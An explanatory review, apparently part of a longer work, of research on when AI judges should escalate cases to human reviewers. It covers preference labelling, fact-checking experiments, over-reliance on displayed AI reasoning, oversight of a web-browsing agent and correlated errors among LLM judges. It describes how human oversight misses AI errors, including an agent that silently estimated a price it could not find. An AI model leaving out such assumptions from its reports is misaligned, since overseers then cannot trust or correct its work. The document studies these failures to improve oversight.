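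As with the parachute item in ChaosNLI, a prediction near 50–50 often reflects a real split among people, so one more label adds little information. The ensemble was meant to avoid selecting such pairs, because its members' predictions should differ only where they have too little training data. To test this, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labeller with a reward model trained on all the data, so they knew the true probability behind each label. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its actual error, at 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error.

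Gleave and Irving suspect that the models in their ensemble were too alike, since all of them started from the same pretrained language model. The small networks in the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games did not share a starting point, and by Gleave and Irving's count, choosing pairs by how much the networks disagreed helped in about three-quarters of those tasks. Gleave and Irving's negative result covers one fairly narrow task and models of modest size. They also chose among existing pairs, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

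The altered labels may explain much of the difference between this result and RLTHF's. Hard pairs had noisy labels in Gleave and Irving's data but consistent ones in Xu and colleagues' version. RLTHF also started with AI labels on every pair, so a human label could correct a mistake as well as add information.

How many mistakes people correct depends on their own accuracy. Suppose the AI judge is wrong on a share $e$ of some group of pairs, and people are wrong on a share $h$, independently of the judge. Human labels fix $e(1-h)$ of the group and spoil $(1-e)h$, so the net improvement per label is

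$$e(1-h) - (1-e)h = e - h$$

If the judge is wrong on 25% of all pairs and people are wrong on 10%, collecting 10,000 human labels on random pairs gains the dataset 1,500 correct labels. If the judge is wrong on 60% of the hard pairs and people on 30%, collecting the same number of labels on hard pairs gains 3,000. But if people are wrong on half of the hard pairs, the gain is only 1,000, less than from random pairs. Targeting hard pairs corrects more labels than random choice only if the judge's error rate rises more than people's on those pairs. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, people's error rate, $h$, was zero by definition. With real reviewers, RLTHF would also repeat each of their mistakes four times.

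### Pairs with a clear difference

A hard pair may not be useful for training even if its label is correct. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt. A reward model estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, a selection rule picked two answers, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers then used the labelled pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how many points each selection rule added to the language model's average score on four benchmarks and to the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

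| Rule for picking two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may be the best (Double Thompson Sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, with the large one assumed better | 13.7 | 10.0 |

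Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse language model than choosing at random. It may have improved the reward model slightly, but the lead of 1.9 points is just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked much better. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, which choose such pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The researchers argue that a comparison between two strong answers gives a weak and noisy signal, while a strong answer next to a poor one makes it clear which to prefer.

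More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to score responses, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the result is a problem for case-by-case routing, because an AI judge tends to escalate close calls, and those may be the pairs that fine-tuning needs least. The rule in the last row of the table doesn't even need labels. It gave the best language model but by far the worst reward model, and reward models seem to need more varied comparisons.

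Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap doesn't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts on which a model is least certain, then the pairs of its responses with the largest estimated gap. The model learned from labels on its own latest responses, a method called online DPO. The rule didn't significantly raise the win rate compared with choosing pairs at random, and it made each cycle of choosing and training take about 20 times as long. Both responses in a pair came from one model of at most 7 billion parameters, so the pool probably contained fewer large gaps than a pool of responses from 30 different models.

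The rule did help when training was unstable. With random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points on general benchmarks, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its scores barely changed. The differences were much smaller for models that trained more stably.

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), in which a system trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to guide which responses to compare. It also adds a small constant to the training signal, which stops performance from collapsing partway through. The tenfold saving reflects the whole combination, not just the choice of pairs. A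 larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the labels and also judged the results. The researchers' projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Theory does little to settle when it helps to choose which cases people label. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), earlier methods based on experimental design mainly offer worst-case guarantees, which don't adapt to how hard a particular problem is. A developer can't use such a guarantee to predict how many labels they would save by selecting cases from a given dataset. The paper proposes a method whose guarantee depends on the problem.

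### Fewer human labels, made with more care

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead sends the hard cases to AI judges and uses people to label the examples that guide them. People carefully label a reference set of pairs, and the pipeline tests its current reward model on that set. For each reference pair, it then retrieves similar pairs from a large unverified pool. It retrieves up to eight if the reward model got the reference pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the model got it right. A group of language models labels the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

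The project tested how much human work helped in a single round. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without them. This gain was smaller than the gain from direct human labelling, but the method costs far less per pair.

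The information and tools people had mattered at least as much as whether they took part. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which is less than the 0.6-point difference the researchers had found between the batches of data before anyone labelled them. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, code execution and other language models.

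The tools presumably lower $h$. A budget that buys 10,000 quick labels on hard pairs might therefore be better spent on 2,000 careful ones. The annotators had to make the final judgement themselves, but those who consult a language model may repeat its mistakes, and then their errors are no longer independent of the judge's.

### Labels that no person checks

Both pipelines can produce good models even though people see very little of the training data. After its human-guided stage, Skywork-Reward-V2 processes tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It keeps a pair's existing label if the reward model agrees with it, and asks language models about the rest. In an experimental version, the developers also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so the reversed labels seem to have been mostly right.

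A rule that is right on average can still entrench a bias. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers the longer response, and RLTHF's first reward model learns to reward length. On one pair, GPT-4o correctly chooses a short, accurate answer over a long, wrong one. The reward model scores the long answer much higher, so the margin is strongly negative. If the margin falls below the range that people review, the pipeline reverses the correct label because it went against the bias. The AI judge and the reward model disagree most on pairs like this, so they would be among the most informative for a person to see.

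In the DPO experiments, the final reward model labelled the full dataset, apparently including the pairs that people had already labelled. A reviewer's answer influenced that model but didn't decide the final label on the pair they had reviewed.

The early human check covers fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or at most about 160 in HH-RLHF. If GPT-4o mislabels one easy pair in 100, there is a 20% chance that a sample of 160 contains no errors, and one or two would look like ordinary noise. The sample also comes entirely from high-margin pairs, so it can't show whether the reversals at the low-margin end of the ranking are correct. A random audit of the finished dataset would include those reversals.

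## How well do people judge the cases they are sent?

Escalating a case is worthwhile only if the person is more likely than the AI judge to get it right. The most detailed measurements of how accurately people judge such cases come from fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, in which Jain and colleagues had people and an AI judge check the same 1,918 sentences.

### The gap that makes routing pay

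The sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority rating as the correct answer.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select quotations as evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and an average of 33 runs were formatted well enough to count. Its confidence was the share of those runs that gave the more common verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

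The researchers recruited 475 human raters through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants. They screened the raters for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and collected five or six ratings per sentence.

The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%, still below the AI). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

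As with training labels, the gain depends on the difference between the human and AI error rates on the reviewed cases. Here, the raters were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. They improved the result despite being less accurate than the AI overall, because their accuracy fell much less on the sentences where the AI was unsure. If it had fallen as much as the AI's, routing would have made the pipeline less accurate.

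Even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%, because the AI made more than half of its errors on sentences it kept. Sending these raters more sentences would not have helped either. With a threshold of 0.75, they would have received 611 sentences instead of 280, but the AI was the better judge of most of the extra ones, so the pipeline would have lost its clear advantage over the AI alone.

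The 1.6-point gain is probably slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds for these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. The gain also required several people per sentence. In a second wave of experiments, single raters working without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, which would reduce the gain to about one point.

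### Why people often make a strong AI worse

In most experiments on people working with AI, a person sees the AI's advice on every case and makes the final decision, so the cases aren't divided between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A $g$ of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

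On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23).

When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone ($g$ = −0.54). One study in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

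The fact-checking experiments provide a strong argument for routing. The AI was better overall, so people judging every sentence with its advice would probably have been less accurate than the AI alone. Instead, people judged only the 280 doubtful sentences, where they were better than the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.35). Only 171 results included the AI's performance alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. That link is exploratory and mostly concerns splitting a task into parts, not sending whole cases to one or the other. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers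 checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

### What to show the reviewer

When an AI judge has searched the web and written out its reasoning, that material could help the reviewer, but it could also mislead them, because the pipeline escalates cases on which the AI is often wrong.

In their second wave, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output, with warnings that it might be misleading. For three of these groups, the table applies a single rater's accuracy to the 280 escalated sentences. The AI had judged 111 of these sentences incorrectly and 169 correctly.

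| What raters saw | AI errors corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less likely to overturn a right verdict, but also much less likely to correct a wrong one. On the sentences the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45% (inferred from the group's overall results). This over-reliance, in which people follow the AI into mistakes they would have avoided on their own, defeats much of the purpose of escalation. The net gain in the table is still slightly higher than with no help, but the difference could easily be chance.

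Showing raters only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. Raters overturned fewer correct verdicts without missing more wrong ones. A likely reason is that the AI can find good sources but draw the wrong conclusion from them, while reviewers who see only the sources can reach their own conclusions.

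The other displays help narrow down what causes over-reliance. A verdict with a confidence score led raters to follow the AI's mistakes, but a verdict alone had no significant effect. Search results without the selected quotations made no measurable difference. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than with no help. The arguments were twice as long as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect many raters ignored them.

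The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes despite the bonus, so carelessness doesn't fully explain over-reliance. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues suggests that asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's would be a cheaper remedy.

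### Practice changes what helps

The researchers got the best result in a further experiment with search results and quotations, where they collected enough ratings to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the whole pipeline reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help.

However, the raters had changed as well as the display. The researchers opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters already had practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the high score.

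In the third wave, raters working without help averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They averaged 74.1% on the escalated sentences, and the pipeline reached 90.3% with their majority vote. It reached 90.5% when raters saw the AI's search results and quotations, so this evidence no longer made a noticeable difference.

The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on the escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They were still more accurate than the AI, which scored 60.5% on those sentences, so even this version of the pipeline beat the AI alone, at 88.9%. But a developer who had tested the display only on beginners might have kept it without noticing that it made practised raters less accurate.

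Practice may not fully explain the improvement. Raters who found the task easy may have been more likely to come back, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Either way, the value of human review depends on who is reviewing at the time and on the AI judge. If a new judge is right on 75% of the cases it escalates, reviewers who are right on 74% of them no longer improve accuracy.

### Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure

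People who know that an AI has handed them a case can infer that it is probably difficult. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether this knowledge affects people's answers. They used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which often take pictures when no animal is there. An AI sorted the photographs, and a routing rule picked out those on which the AI was unreliable.

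The researchers asked 198 people to judge 80 of these difficult photographs each. For some photographs, they told participants that the AI had deferred to a person. For others, they gave the AI's verdict, both pieces of information or neither. The AI was right on half of the photographs in the test.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Seeing the AI's verdict lowered their accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult photograph, but didn't measure how long people spent on each one.

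Showing the verdict did harm because wrong verdicts changed more answers than right ones did. When people saw the verdict but weren't told that the AI had deferred, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points if the AI was wrong and rose by only 5.1 points if it was right. People already agreed with most of the AI's right verdicts, so those verdicts changed fewer answers.

Routing also achieves little when people and AI find the same cases hard, as they did with the photographs. When people didn't see the AI's verdict, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had judged correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. In the full test set, the AI was right on 57.7% of the photographs it escalated. At those rates, these participants would have scored about 60% on the escalated photographs, only two points more than the AI, compared with a lead of nearly 11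 points in the fact-checking experiments.

Bondi and colleagues warn that the effect of the message may not carry over to other tasks, and another study supports this warning. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the clinician had to decide which conditions to treat. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

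In one group, the clinicians saw all the predictions, including the wrong ones. In another, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These were the results for the conditions on which the AI was unreliable:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
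| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions kept clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments than they did with no AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Participants had to confirm that the message didn't mean this, so a clear explanation may not be enough. Clinicians may also have missed treatments because the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

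The two experiments differ in what else the person could see. In the photograph experiment, the AI either gave a verdict on the whole case or gave none. The clinicians saw some of the AI's predictions for the same patient and had to fill in the rest. A reviewer who receives one doubtful claim from a long response and can still see the AI's verdicts on the other claims is more like the clinicians. Hiding all the verdicts might avoid the problem, though neither experiment tested this in a pipeline with an AI judge.

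### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent's work is harder to check than a single sentence, because a wrong result may come from one step among dozens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and it shows an approval prompt before any action that can't be undone. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

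In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and where they live affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

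These errors didn't trigger a request for approval, because estimating a ticket price isn't an irreversible action. When the system did request approval, participants could only accept or reject the proposed action, and four of them wanted to be able to suggest an alternative. A person can decide every case such a system sends them and still have no influence on the choices that determine the result.

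Participants in the second study judged whether finished answers were correct. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

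People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This resembles the over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments, where showing raters reasoning and a verdict led them to accept wrong conclusions. A sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried out each step correctly. But participants found it hard to judge an answer when the summary left out how the agent had reached it.

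For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster ($g$ = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed ($g$ = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display ($g$ = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the increase in confidence is a reason to test displays by how many errors people find rather than how sure they feel.

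In a larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

These studies support the claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. They don't show how well people would do if a routing rule pointed them to a doubtful step. A warning could help, as it did with the photographs, but the rule would first have to identify an estimated ticket price as doubtful. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of situations. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial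 checking tasks, which leaves a gap between the research and actual work. Someone who has to pay for the aquarium passes may check the price more carefully than someone in an experiment.

### Workload, and a queue of only hard cases

Routing saves less time than the drop in cases suggests, because the cases sent to people tend to take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would send people about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, and that reviewing them would take about 3 hours instead of 302. But the 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every photograph, and they estimated that an easy one takes about one second. At that rate for the easy ones, checking all the photographs would take about 33 hours, so reviewing the 1% sent to people would still take 8 or 9% of that time.

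In the fact-checking experiments, raters in the first wave, working without help on sentences from the full set, rated 25 per hour. Raters in the second wave saw only sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and averaged 14 per hour. At those rates, rating each of the 280 escalated sentences once would take about 20 hours, compared with 76 hours for the full set. The escalated sentences therefore make up 15% of the set but would take 26% of the time needed to rate all of it.

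The slower pace may be due mainly to the help raters received, rather than to harder sentences. Nine of the ten groups in the second wave also had material from the AI to read, and every kind of help increased the time per sentence. In the third wave, raters returned to the full set, most of them with help, and averaged only 13 sentences an hour. A developer who adds evidence to improve reviewers' accuracy should therefore expect to pay for more of their time.

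These experiments don't test whether reviewing only hard cases makes people tired and careless over a full day, or over months of a job such as content moderation. Jain and colleagues' participants could work for one to three hours per experiment, and the analysis used only the first 28 or 42 sentences from each person. Bondi and colleagues' survey took 20 to 30 minutes. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 with no AI), but each of them judged only nine patients.

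Reviewers who see only escalated cases might learn to check the AI's verdicts, because they would find about four in ten of them wrong. Reviewers who see the verdict on every case find that the AI is usually right, and may carry that trust over to the cases where it is wrong. This could partly explain why the fullest display did harm in the third wave, when raters saw the AI's output on easy sentences as well as hard ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the raters had also become more skilled, which may fully explain the result.

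The effect on skill is just as uncertain. Reviewers who no longer see ordinary cases might forget what they look like and lose the ability to recognise unusual ones. The improvement among Jain and colleagues' raters doesn't settle this, because many of them had practised on the full range of sentences and some had done fact-checking for other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their 2026 analysis doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

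Learning when they were wrong may help reviewers more than seeing more cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. Experiments that did had somewhat better results, though the difference was tentative. In experiments that provided AI explanations, people working with the AI outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone when they also received feedback, but did worse than that baseline when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the results.

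Many pipelines give reviewers no such feedback, because the reviewer's answer becomes the final label and nobody checks it. A developer can provide some by mixing in easy and hard cases that experts have already settled, then showing reviewers the correct answers afterwards. This would keep reviewers in practice on ordinary cases and measure how often they are right on hard ones. The developer needs that measurement to judge whether escalation is worth its cost.

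## What happens to the errors the AI judge does not flag?

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, about 53% of the AI judge's errors were in sentences that were not escalated, so its verdict stood. They don't count these errors, but the number can be estimated from the accuracies they report. The judge was 87.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, so it made about 236 errors. It was 60.5% accurate on the 280 escalated sentences, which accounts for about 111 of those errors and leaves about 125 among the other 1,638 sentences.

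Reviewers can correct only what they see. As they improve, the errors that remain are increasingly in the accepted cases:

| Who decided the 280 escalated sentences | Errors there | Errors in accepted cases | Share of errors in accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI judge | 111 | 125 | 53% |
| People without help, by majority | 80 | 125 | 61% |
| People with search results and quotations, by majority | 43 | 125 | 74% |

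Sending every sentence to people would not have solved this. The same percentages imply that an unaided majority would have been right on about 82% of the accepted sentences, compared with 92% for the AI, so replacing the AI's verdicts on those sentences would have meant about 292 errors instead of 125. The higher figure in the paper's appendix would raise the majority's accuracy to 87%, still below the AI's.

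Using people's answers to find the 125 errors would also have been hard. Even if people's errors were independent of the AI's, which is optimistic, they would have disagreed with the AI on about 375 accepted sentences, and the AI would have been wrong on only about 103 of those. A disagreement on an accepted case is therefore a reason for a better-qualified person to check it, but doesn't prove that the AI was wrong.

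### Labels only where the judge was unsure

The 125 unflagged errors can be counted only because trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence. A working pipeline has human labels only for the cases it escalates. Even with perfect reviewers, the developer would learn of only the 111 errors that the routing rule flagged. The rule would appear to catch every error, although it caught 47% of them.

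Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, their records can't show how many ill patients the first examination missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions from electrical recordings, relates this to the selective labels problem in machine learning, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

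*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment records for the loans its officers had approved, so if the AI would have refused one of those loans, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no such record for applicants whom the AI would have approved but the officers had refused, because they never received loans. In a judging pipeline, the AI's own confidence determines which cases have a human verdict to check against.

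Without further assumptions, the labels on escalated cases provide very little information about the AI judge's overall accuracy. The judge was right on 169 of the 280 escalated sentences. It could have been right on all of the other 1,638 or on none of them, so its accuracy on the whole set could be anything from 8.8% to 94.2%. That range is 85.4 points wide because the pipeline accepted 85.4% of the sentences without human review, and the range widens as a pipeline accepts a larger share of cases.

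The 8.8% is implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the accepted cases. Applying the 39.5% error rate from the escalated cases would give about 647 unflagged errors, five times the actual number. If accuracy rises with confidence below the threshold, a developer could more sensibly assume that it keeps rising above the threshold. This would have worked reasonably well for Jain and colleagues, whose confidence scores were fairly well calibrated. But it fails when the judge is confidently wrong, which is the problem the developer is trying to detect.

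*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what that label would be. Loan officers can break this condition by acting on impressions they don't record, but a pipeline that routes only by recorded confidence satisfies it. Second, every kind of case must have a real chance of getting a label. Unless the developer adds a random audit, the pipeline breaks this condition because cases above the confidence threshold never get a label.

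*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. It proposes drawing on cases where experts decide consistently. But no expert has decided the cases a judging pipeline accepts without human review, so the only consistency available there is among AI judges, which can all make the same mistake.

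### Two error rates for the same pipeline

The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, aim to limit a different quantity, the share of the AI's errors that no person reviews:

$$\text{share of errors unreviewed} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times \text{error rate on accepted cases}}{\text{error rate on all cases}}$$

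In the fact-checking pipeline, the share of all errors that go unflagged is 0.854 × 7.6% / 12.3%, or 53%. It would therefore meet a target of at most 10% errors among accepted verdicts while letting more than half of all errors through. This is likely with an accurate judge, because even a low error rate adds up over many accepted cases.

A developer needs the first measure to know how far to trust an accepted label, and the second to know whether people would discover a recurring fault. The second can overstate how well reviewers do, because Gibbs and colleagues assume that a person who reviews an error always corrects it. Even the best reviewers in the table left 43 errors among the escalated sentences.

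### Errors that different judges share

A rule that sends cases to humans when AI judges disagree can't catch an error that all the judges make. Kohli (2026) measured how often this happens in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators.

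All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items. On 29 of these (9.1%), that answer differed from the human majority. If the judges' errors had been independent, this rate would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but chose different wrong answers.

Disagreement among the judges still helped find errors, but only with a lot of human review. The judges' majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. Escalating every item with any dissent would have sent people 251 of those errors, but 681 items in total. Accepting some items despite dissent would reduce the number people review, but let more errors through.

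To summarise the overlap, Kohli calculates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

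Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers and 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though their developers differ. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning first made their errors more alike.

Annotators disagree on many ChaosNLI items, so some of the 29 unanimous errors may be contested cases. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

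### Better judges, more overlap

More accurate judges make fewer errors, but their errors seem to overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern across large sets of models. It also found that two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response in 91 to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five open-weight judges averaged 66% on the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

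When there are only two responses to choose from, two judges that are both wrong must agree. At the rates Hossain and colleagues report, when one of the three strong judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A rule that compares two of these judges and escalates their disagreements would send only about 6% of pairs to people, but it would miss about 60% of the first judge's errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, it would miss about 72%.

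Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all appear to fail on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their weaker judges. But label mistakes matter more for judges that are wrong on only 8% of pairs, because a few mislabelled pairs could account for much of their apparent error.

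Adding a weaker judge is one way to get more independent votes. The correlation between a strong judge's errors and an open-weight judge's was only 0.07. At that correlation, escalating the pairs on which a strong and a weak judge disagree would catch roughly 55% of the strong judge's errors, compared with 40% when both judges are strong. But it would escalate about 35% of all pairs, and the strong judge would have been right on about seven-eighths of those. Reviewers who mostly see the weak judge's mistakes may also start to assume the strong judge is right.

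More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes have not solved the problem either. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues designed a filter that gives less weight to agreement among judges with similar errors. But when they used small samples of trusted labels to choose a method for each of eight factuality datasets, they selected plain majority voting every time.

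Models also share errors in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without a reference answer there was no way to tell which model to believe.

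In evaluation, shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better when they treated the votes as independent, but not when they treated each pair as a single observation.

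### Familiar text

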